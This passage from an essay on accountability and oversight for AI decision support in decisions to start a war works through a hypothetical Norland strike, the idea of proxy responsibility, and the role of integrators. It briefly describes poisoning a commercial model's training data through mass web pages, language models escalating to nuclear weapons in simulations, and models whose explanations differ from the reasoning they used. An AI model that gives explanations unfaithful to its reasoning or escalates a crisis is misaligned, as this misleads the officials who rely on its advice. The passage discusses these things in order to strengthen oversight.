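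Without an oversight body, Norland as a state would probably still be responsible under international law, unless Deeks's exception for reasonable mistakes applied. The prime minister gave the order and may lose office over it. But he will say that he relied on the best assessment available, and the defence minister will say that she passed on what the system produced. The analysts could not check the number, and the contractor delivered what the ministry had ordered. Nobody had the job of asking whether the system could tell an exercise from an attack, so nobody answers for the 87% figure, even though the state and the prime minister may answer for the strike.

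Suppose that Norland had an oversight body and that one member, an engineer, had to test the system on past exercises. Sienknecht's brief doesn't assign tasks to named members, but the proposal works much better if someone does. If the engineer found the flaw and told the cabinet, the prime minister knew the risk and bears most of the blame. If she never ran the test, she is responsible for not running it, and the prime minister is still responsible for going to war on a single forecast.

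She may also have run every reasonable test without finding the flaw. She can then explain in public what happened and advise the government to withdraw the system, but she has done nothing to deserve blame for 300 deaths. If the prime minister was equally careful, there is a responsibility gap in the strict sense, and the body does not close it. It makes such cases rarer by giving people duties they either met or failed to meet.

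### Scapegoats, secrecy and speed

The engineer would make a convenient scapegoat because she is far junior to the prime minister, few voters have heard of her, and her name is on the test report. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, warns that procedures and machine output can insulate leaders from the moral weight of their decisions, and that tracing a decision is different from holding someone to account for it. Filler wants the burden to remain with the people who decide when and how to use force. But Filler thinks it may also be wrong to refuse an AI system that could reasonably reduce civilian harm.

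Leaders could also try to avoid responsibility by saying that the body's experts had approved the system. Because the body only advises, this would be a poor excuse, but it might still work politically. Oversight may also increase deference to machines. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges and found that human oversight and outside regulation, especially international regulation, were among the factors shaping their trust in AI. If officers trust a system more because someone oversees it, an oversight body could add to the automation bias it should counteract. The survey measured attitudes, so it cannot show what officers would do in a crisis.

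More direct evidence comes from the conduct of war. Küsters and Conradie (2026), in *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, examine AI-enabled targeting, including in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. They conclude that there is nominally a human in the loop, but that incentives, automation bias, opacity and political resistance to accountability undermine oversight. A cabinet usually has longer to think than a targeting cell, but the political resistance is likely to be at least as strong.

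Secrecy would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether the body was doing its job. Members from civil society would probably need security clearance, and could not tell the public if a cabinet ignored them. Sienknecht recognises part of this problem when she notes that decision-support systems attract less public debate than autonomous weapons. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a state can keep all the records needed to attribute an attack to it under international law, and still disclose nothing to its parliament, an oversight body or the public. The paper proposes a framework for notifying the legislature, but assumes that suitable oversight institutions already exist. Under such a framework, the body Sienknecht proposes could report to the legislature.

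Time is a harder limit on the oversight body. Osonde Osoba, another contributor to the policy report, describes a hypothetical case in which inefficient governance procedures weaken deterrence by slowing a state's decisions. A committee of lawyers, ethicists and engineers could not usefully meet when a missile warning leaves only minutes. It would have to do most of its work beforehand, by testing systems and deciding how their output should reach the cabinet. Similarly, Yee-Kuang Heng of the University of Tokyo recommends that governments make a habit of questioning AI output before a crisis begins.

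The oversight body's workload could also be very large. The American intelligence community alone has 18 organisations. Erskine and Miller think different organisations will probably use their own AI systems, so a president might receive competing assessments in a crisis. A single body would need to understand all of these systems, or at least know which had failed before and in what circumstances.

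### Erskine, Logan and Osoba

Erskine is more concerned that leaders will forget the responsibility they already have. She calls this the risk of misplaced responsibility, in which people come to believe that an AI system can replace them as responsible agents, and war then seems easier to justify. She also warns of "predicted permissibility", in which a system's output makes the judgement that a war would be justified seem more certain than it is. In her view, responsibility for the resort to force remains with political and military leaders and the relevant executive and legislative bodies, and guidance from a machine "neither redirects nor dilutes" it. She wants governments to say so explicitly, to teach leaders that such outputs are guesses based on data, and to design systems that are hard to mistake for responsible agents.

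Taken literally, this leaves no responsibility for a proxy to take over. Sienknecht's wording could even encourage the illusion that Erskine fears, because taking responsibility for a machine's "decisions" means treating its outputs as decisions. Erskine has the better starting point for decision support, since leaders decide on war and should answer for it, while proxies answer only for the quality of the advice. Her position is harder to apply to automated self-defence, where no leader has judged the situation.

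Because Erskine counts organisations such as states as moral agents, she can blame the state itself even when no official is at fault. Sienknecht looks for individuals to hold responsible, which is harder but worth trying because the burden of punishing a state falls largely on citizens who had no part in the decision.

Sarah Logan of the Australian National University focuses on evidence. When officials in Western democracies deliberate about war, they produce minutes and other records, which others can later use to hold them to account for an unjust or illegal war. AI may leave parts of this process uncertain instead of documented. Logan draws on the rules of evidence in international criminal law rather than asking for transparent algorithms. Those rules make it possible to apportion accountability without internal records or certainty about how the decision was made.

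Logan's approach has the advantage of not requiring a government to have set up a good committee in advance. In the Norland case, investigators could consider what the prime minister could have known, even if nobody could reconstruct how the system arrived at 87%. However, the approach works only after the war has begun, and only if some court or inquiry has the authority to judge the people involved. Sienknecht's body could prevent a mistake, and if it failed to, any written advice it had given would be useful evidence.

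Osoba proposes a minimal standard for governing AI in military decision-making, adapted from the private sector, to foster a culture of accountability throughout an organisation. Like Logan, Osoba doubts that technical explanations of opaque systems will settle who is accountable. A standard could cover many systems at once and would not require a committee to meet in a crisis. It might have obliged Norland to test its system on past exercises. But a culture of accountability does not determine who answers for a particular failure, so Norland would still have needed to name the person who ran the test and give that person a way to reach the cabinet.

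## Developers, integrators and users of AI in decisions on war

In the Norland case, the engineer who tests the system neither built it nor uses it to decide on war. Sienknecht has written two articles with Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller on the people who build such systems and fit them into government. Chiodo, a mathematician at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, leads a project on ethics in mathematics. Müller, a founding member of that project, researches mathematics education at the University of Cologne. The articles are more practical than Sienknecht's work on proxy responsibility and deal mainly with how to prevent harmful advice on war.

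### Path dependency and the education of developers

Path dependency means that early choices limit later ones, because changing course becomes harder with time. In *Educating AI developers to prevent harmful path dependency in AI resort-to-force decision making* (2024), Chiodo, Müller and Sienknecht apply the idea to AI. They argue that many developers have only a rudimentary ethical understanding of what they build, and that a minor flaw can grow into a harmful decision.

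This might happen with Norland's system. Its developers chose training data with hardly any military build-ups that ended peacefully. If officials then set alert levels to match the system's output, and analysts learned to write their briefings around it, correcting the data would mean redoing all of that work. Few people in the cabinet room would know that anyone had chosen the data.

The article's remedy is education. Developers would work through ten "pillars of responsible AI development", each with detailed questions about their decisions. For example, they would ask what goal they have trained the system to pursue, what that goal leads to in real life, and what they will do if the system malfunctions.

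Chiodo and colleagues overstate the case when they hold that only clear training of this kind can avoid harmful path dependencies. A developer who understands the problem may still have a deadline and an employer who wants the product finished. A customer who can refuse delivery may achieve more than a course would. In the policy report that Erskine prepared, Ashley Deeks recommends using that leverage to write contracts that would give the defence department a good view of a system's data, training and limitations.

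### Three groups in one system

*Integrators at war*, which appeared as a preprint in January 2025 and in its final form a year later, extends the discussion from developers to everyone involved with the AI. Müller and colleagues describe them as parts of a socio-technical system, in which people, organisation, task and technology shape one another. The concept goes back to Eric Trist's research on British coal mining in the 1950s. Researchers first used it to improve how organisations work, while Müller and colleagues use it to find out where things go wrong. Improving only the technology tends to create unplanned interactions, some of them harmful. Müller and colleagues think armed forces are moving towards this imbalance, with powerful AI and comparatively poorly educated staff.

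They distinguish three groups:

- Developers create the AI system. They include software engineers and data scientists.
- Integrators fit it into the existing structures of the military and government. They include project managers, lawyers, and experts in security and human factors.
- Users rely on it. They include politicians, military leaders and their advisers.

One person can belong to more than one group. A lawyer may first check that a company can lawfully build a system and later that a government can lawfully use it. Integrators differ from ordinary systems engineers, who mostly coordinate teams of engineers and rarely have to explain their work to ministers.

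People rarely notice integrators who do their job well. When something fails, they tend to blame a design fault or a user's error, and overlook the possibility that a sound system and a competent user were poorly matched. Müller and colleagues give an example from 1942, when American codebreakers wanted to confirm that the Japanese codeword "AF" meant Midway. The Americans broadcast a false message about a water shortage on the island, and the Japanese soon reported that "AF" was running low on water. Better training might have taught the Japanese senders to vary their codewords.

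In the best practice that Müller and colleagues present, integration starts long before a system is ready. Political and military officials discuss a problem that technology might solve, and integrators should join them at this stage to explain what is feasible. The three groups then agree on a specification. Developers gather data and train the model with help from users, integrators and the intelligence services, and test it rigorously. Next, the integrators put it into the decision process, where it has to add to what analysts and other sources already provide. Users learn to interpret its output, and their feedback leads to further changes. After that, someone has to maintain and update the system and have a plan for shutting it down in an emergency. A government that buys a finished commercial model misses most of the early stages.

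### Why the decision to start a war is harder

Armed forces understand decisions within a war fairly well, because they rehearse them and keep improving how they make them. A war involves many decisions to use force but only one to begin, and that one typically concerns a new enemy, so data from earlier wars may mislead. Developers often improve a weak system by giving it better data or building expert knowledge into it. Müller and colleagues doubt that either will work for decisions to begin a war, because there is too little data and nobody understands leaders' reasoning about such decisions well enough to express it in mathematics.

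It is also very hard to tell when the advice was wrong. People who use a secret code know what they want from it, and they learn it has failed when the enemy acts on their messages. A cabinet that consults an AI system may want nothing more definite than good advice. If the system predicts an attack and Norland strikes first, the attack never comes, whether or not the prediction was right.

This is the article's best argument, though it applies more to some outputs than to others. If Norland had waited three days, everyone would have seen that no attack came. A ministry could also score a system on hundreds of smaller predictions, such as whether an exercise will end on schedule or a neighbour will call up its reservists. Bad scores would be a reason to ignore the system's advice on war, though good scores would not prove that advice sound. Nobody can check the recommendation to strike, because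 that would mean comparing two futures when only one of them happens.

### Powerful users and the Signal chat

Integrators have to understand both developers and users, who often know little about each other. A minister using the system can overrule an integrator, or dismiss one who works as an outside consultant, so integrators may keep quiet about faults. Müller and colleagues compare the problem to the US Congress buying Abrams tanks that the Army did not want.

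A system for a cabinet is also hard to test in the ordinary way, because it has only a handful of users, who may all leave office after the next election. A software company can show two versions of a screen to thousands of people and keep the one that works better. Cabinet users also may not want the careful version. In an American military experiment with planning software, described in 2003, users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer but more complex method.

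Integrators have power mainly because nobody can introduce the system properly without them. Müller and colleagues leave open whether integrators should use this power to influence how a government decides on war. There is a democratic reason for caution, since an integrator who blocked a system because they disliked an elected government's politics would be as worrying as a minister who ignored a warning.

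The article's recent example is from March 2025, when senior members of the US government discussed an impending military operation in Yemen on Signal, a publicly available messaging app. They had accidentally added Jeffrey Goldberg, a journalist at *The Atlantic*, who followed the discussion in real time and later reported on it. One official's iPhone had stored the wrong number for a contact after an automatic suggestion. The encryption worked and nobody hacked the chat. Müller and colleagues have no doubt that well-trained integrators would have noticed the risk of using a phone that updates its own contacts and cannot verify who a number belongs to.

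They are probably right, but only if someone had asked the integrators. The American government has secure channels for such discussions, but the officials chose an app on their phones instead. The same could happen with a chatbot, because a minister who finds the approved model slow or too cautious can open the public one. Müller and colleagues warn integrators not to add so many safeguards that a powerful user bypasses the system.

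### The ten pillars

The pillars began as a guide to mathematical work in general. In the *Manifesto for the Responsible Development of Mathematical Works* (2023), Chiodo and Müller divided such work into ten stages, from preparing a project to maintaining the finished product. The 2024 article adapted them for developers of AI for decisions on war, and *Integrators at war* extended them to integrators and users. The table paraphrases the integrators' version as a checklist. Its last column shows which groups Müller and colleagues rate as generally lacking awareness of each point.

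| Pillar | What integrators should ask | Weakest groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Initialisation | Can we integrate this system responsibly, and should we? | Developers |
| 2. Diversity and perspectives | Do we, our superiors and our suppliers know enough about decisions on war, and about our own biases? | Developers |
| 3. Handling data and development | Did our suppliers have the right to use this data, and do they keep it secure? | Users |
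| 4. Data manipulation and output inference | Can our suppliers ensure good data, and can our users handle the output? | Users |
| 5. Interpretation of the problem and its solution | What goal does the system pursue, and whom does that affect? | Users |
| 6. Communication and documentation | Have we recorded our work and told the people who need to know? | None |
| 7. Falsifiability and feedback loops | Could anyone show that the system is wrong, and does its use affect what it later learns? | Developers |
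| 8. Explainability and safe AI | Can we explain how the system works in its new setting, and does anyone monitor it? | None |
| 9. Technical artefacts and processes have politics | What political effects does our work have, and why should people trust it? | Developers |
| 10. Emergency response strategies | What will we do when something goes wrong, and who will support us? | Developers, integrators |

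Developers and users have different weaknesses, which is the main reason for having integrators between them. The ratings are informed opinion based on the authors' experience of working with mathematicians and AI experts, not on a survey. The last row is the most troubling, because it means that integrators are unprepared when a government would need them most.

Most guidelines on military AI state goals, such as reliability or lawfulness, and leave others to work out how to reach them. The pillars roughly follow the order of the work, so a project manager could start using them straight away.

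Müller and colleagues call the pillars tried and tested in industry, research and teaching. *Our Experience and Learnings from the Cambridge University Ethics in Mathematics Course* describes how students of mathematics, policy, law and philosophy used them in 2023/24 to plan a system for bus routes and timetables. The students were tempted to look for solutions at once, but spent more than 15 hours discussing what the system might do to citizens, democracy and the environment. This suggests that the pillars make people slow down and see more problems. However, a city can correct a bad timetable within weeks, and nobody on the course could fire the students for raising a problem.

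Müller and colleagues report no trial in a defence ministry. A war game could provide a modest test. Two teams would receive the same AI system with hidden flaws, but only one would have an integrator with the checklist. If that team found no more flaws than the other, the pillars would need more work.

### An off-the-shelf language model

Müller and colleagues apply the pillars to an imagined government short of time and money. The government adopts a commercial language model to translate, summarise and analyse information, and to make recommendations that affect decisions on war. American AI companies already supply such models to defence agencies, sometimes under confusing terms. Erskine and Miller note that Meta's published policy still forbids using its Llama model for warfare, while Meta's partners offer modified versions under more permissive rules.

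**Whether to use it at all.** Under the first pillar, the integrator has to consider advising against the model. Nobody designed it for decisions on war, users may rely on it too much, and it could shift power from an elected government to a private company. The integrator would compare it with a model built in-house and with the existing process, which may be the best option. But the other nine pillars matter mostly if the model is used, and someone hired to integrate a system has an obvious reason to recommend it. It would be safer to give this decision to people whose jobs do not depend on the outcome, such as members of an oversight body.

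**Training data.** The third pillar is hard to satisfy because outsiders can rarely inspect the data a commercial model was trained on. An enemy might have poisoned it by creating millions of web pages with the message that one should never attack a certain country. Even without sabotage, the data may contain too much fiction or too many accounts of wars that went well. Sarah Logan writes in the policy report that companies have little commercial reason to cooperate with intelligence agencies, and that online text is mostly in English, which makes it a poor basis for judging a country whose people debate war in another language. An integrator can ask the company about the data but cannot force it to answer, which is another reason to settle the matter in the contract, as Deeks recommends.

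**Falsifiability.** Under the seventh pillar, the integrator would set up the model to justify its recommendations in detail and cite facts that people can verify. This would help people check the facts more than the reasoning. Müller and colleagues themselves mention cases in which a model's explanation differed from the reasoning it had used.

The pillar also covers feedback loops. If companies train later models on decisions that earlier models influenced, performance may decline. Two hostile states might also each rely on a language model that classifies the other's precautions as preparations for an attack. Müller and colleagues suggest using espionage to learn whether an opponent relies on such models, and adding "action rate limiters" to slow an escalating exchange. A limiter would be most useful in automated self-defence, where no cabinet meets to slow the exchange, but it would also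 be hardest to accept there because speed is the reason for automating.

**Emergency response.** An unusual military exercise by a neighbour could make a model fail, as one did in Norland. For the tenth pillar, Müller and colleagues would never let the model act autonomously, and would give the government one central way to switch it off. Several people would have to verify its advice independently before an attack. Weapons used in a first strike would have a last-minute abort mechanism. The pillar also includes diplomatic channels for calming a crisis and a policy on restitution for an attack that proved unwarranted.

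An integrator can arrange the switch and the checks. The rest is up to weapons manufacturers, diplomats and finance ministers. An abort mechanism also gives the enemy something new to hack. The independent checks are the most valuable measure, as long as the people making them don't all start from the model's summary.

### Old evidence on escalation and creativity

The case against using a language model at all relies heavily on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues. In their simulated crises, language models sometimes escalated suddenly and went further than humans do, even to nuclear weapons. The models in that study are now several generations old. Müller and colleagues also conclude from it that models are safer after their developers give them safety training. If so, escalation depends partly on how a company trains its model, and a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.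 A newer model could escalate less, or it could be more persuasive when it is wrong.

The study is still a good reason to test the exact model a government wants to use, and to retest it after every update. Researchers have begun to build tests for related dangers, such as *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of legal risk, moral harm and regional bias in military decisions by language models. A further limit of simulations between models is that they do not show what a cabinet would do with a model's advice.

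Müller and colleagues also say that AI lacks creativity because it bases its decisions on the past, but this no longer holds as a general claim. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP that Anthropic and then OpenAI released on 23 November 2026. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and had been open since the late 1970s. The systems learned from past mathematics, but there was no existing proof for them to copy.

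People can check a mathematical proof line by line, and both proofs came with versions that a program called Lean can check automatically. No such program exists for a new theory of why Sudland is moving its launchers. A creative system might suggest an innocent explanation that every analyst had missed, or it might equally invent a convincing threat that nobody could rule out before the cabinet had to decide. The argument in *Integrators at war* would lose little without the claim about creativity, because advice on war is hard to check however inventive the adviser is.

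### Training and standing

Müller and colleagues want integrators to receive mandatory induction training in the ten pillars. They note that many universities offer no such training, and that nobody has yet worked out what a course should contain. They also want governments to raise integrators' standing by treating the role as complex and safety-critical, not as a junior technical job, and by reflecting this in their contracts. Integrators and users should hold regular facilitated discussions during both installation and later maintenance. The role should have minimum standards, ideally compatible across allied countries.

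The contracts matter most, because an integrator trained to recognise a fault still has good reason not to mention it if a minister can dismiss them immediately. Protection from dismissal would help, as would a right to record an objection with someone other than the user who overruled it. Müller and colleagues do not go into this much detail.

In their brief for Erskine's policy report, the three also call for research on power imbalances between the groups and for clear rules on who is accountable if something goes wrong, but they do not propose the rules. Proxy responsibility needs such rules, because otherwise the integrators only add to the number of people among whom responsibility is spread.

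### Heng and Vold on the people who decide

Yee-Kuang Heng focuses on the users and the analysts who brief them. In the policy report, Heng argues that governments should not neglect educating people in their hurry to train better AI models. Analysts would learn the basics of AI and "futures literacy", the skill of imagining several ways events might develop. Heng also wants Australia to add a "challenge function" to its work on comparing military strength, so that someone is responsible for disputing analysts' conclusions and the output of their AI systems.

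Britain's Ministry of Defence set a precedent before the current AI systems existed. In 2018, after an official inquiry criticised the government's case for invading Iraq, it issued a handbook that encouraged staff at every level to challenge plans. Iraq shows that governments can talk themselves into a war without AI. Heng's proposal addresses a problem that integrators cannot solve alone, since only a change in users' habits would stop a minister from turning to a public chatbot. But ministers have little time for courses, and a short one may increase their confidence more than their skill.

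Karina Vold, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, is more hopeful about decision support. Vold points out that many AI systems help people with tasks such as remembering, searching, planning and reasoning, rather than acting on their own. Leaders who use them well could gain a critical strategic advantage. Norland might use such a system to find every earlier Sudland exercise in the archives within minutes and leave the conclusion to the analysts.

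Vold still wants governments to regulate and continually monitor such tools, because a tool that people use constantly can become part of how they think, and their thinking may suffer if the tool changes or stops working. Müller and colleagues have a similar worry about commercial models, so they would have integrators watch for updates. However, the company decides when to update an off-the-shelf model, unless the government's contract guarantees a fixed version.
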